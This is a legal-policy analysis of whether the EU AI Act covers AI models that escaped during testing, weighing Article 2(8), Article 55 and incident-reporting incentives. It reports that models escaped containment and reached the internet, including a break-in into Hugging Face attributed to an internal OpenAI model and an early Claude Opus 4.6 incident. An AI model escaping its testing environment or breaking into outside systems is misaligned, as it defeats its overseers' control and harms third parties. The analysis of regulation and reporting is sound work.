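Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a disagreement over whether the EU AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides' comments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it a stretch to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but said the Act becomes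 enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's argument makes practical sense, but the Act's text gives it limited support. A break-in can harm European customers even if nobody offered them the model. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption, and these models did reach the real internet. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather reliable data, and an accident hardly fits that definition.

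The Commission has a better argument if the company was already using the model for its own work. According to a memorandum summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, raises the same issue about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". Much may depend on whether OpenAI was still testing that model or had begun to use it, and on whether anyone used it in the EU.

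Article 55 offers another route because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. This fits the view of people familiar with the matter, as reported by Stanciuc, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is stronger for a test version of a model that later went on sale, such as the early Claude Opus 4.6 involved in the January incident, than for a model that OpenAI never released.

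The outcome matters for a system's goals because developers train a model before anyone sells it. If the exemption covers everything up to the sale, the Act gives developers less reason to prevent a dangerous tendency from causing harm during development. Other laws may still apply. In California, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

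Enforcement could also discourage companies from looking for such incidents. Anthropic found its four cases by searching its own records, and a company that expects a large fine for whatever it finds may search less carefully. Independent experts who advise the Commission already worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. The Commission could reduce this problem by setting much lower fines for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly than for those it conceals or never looks for.
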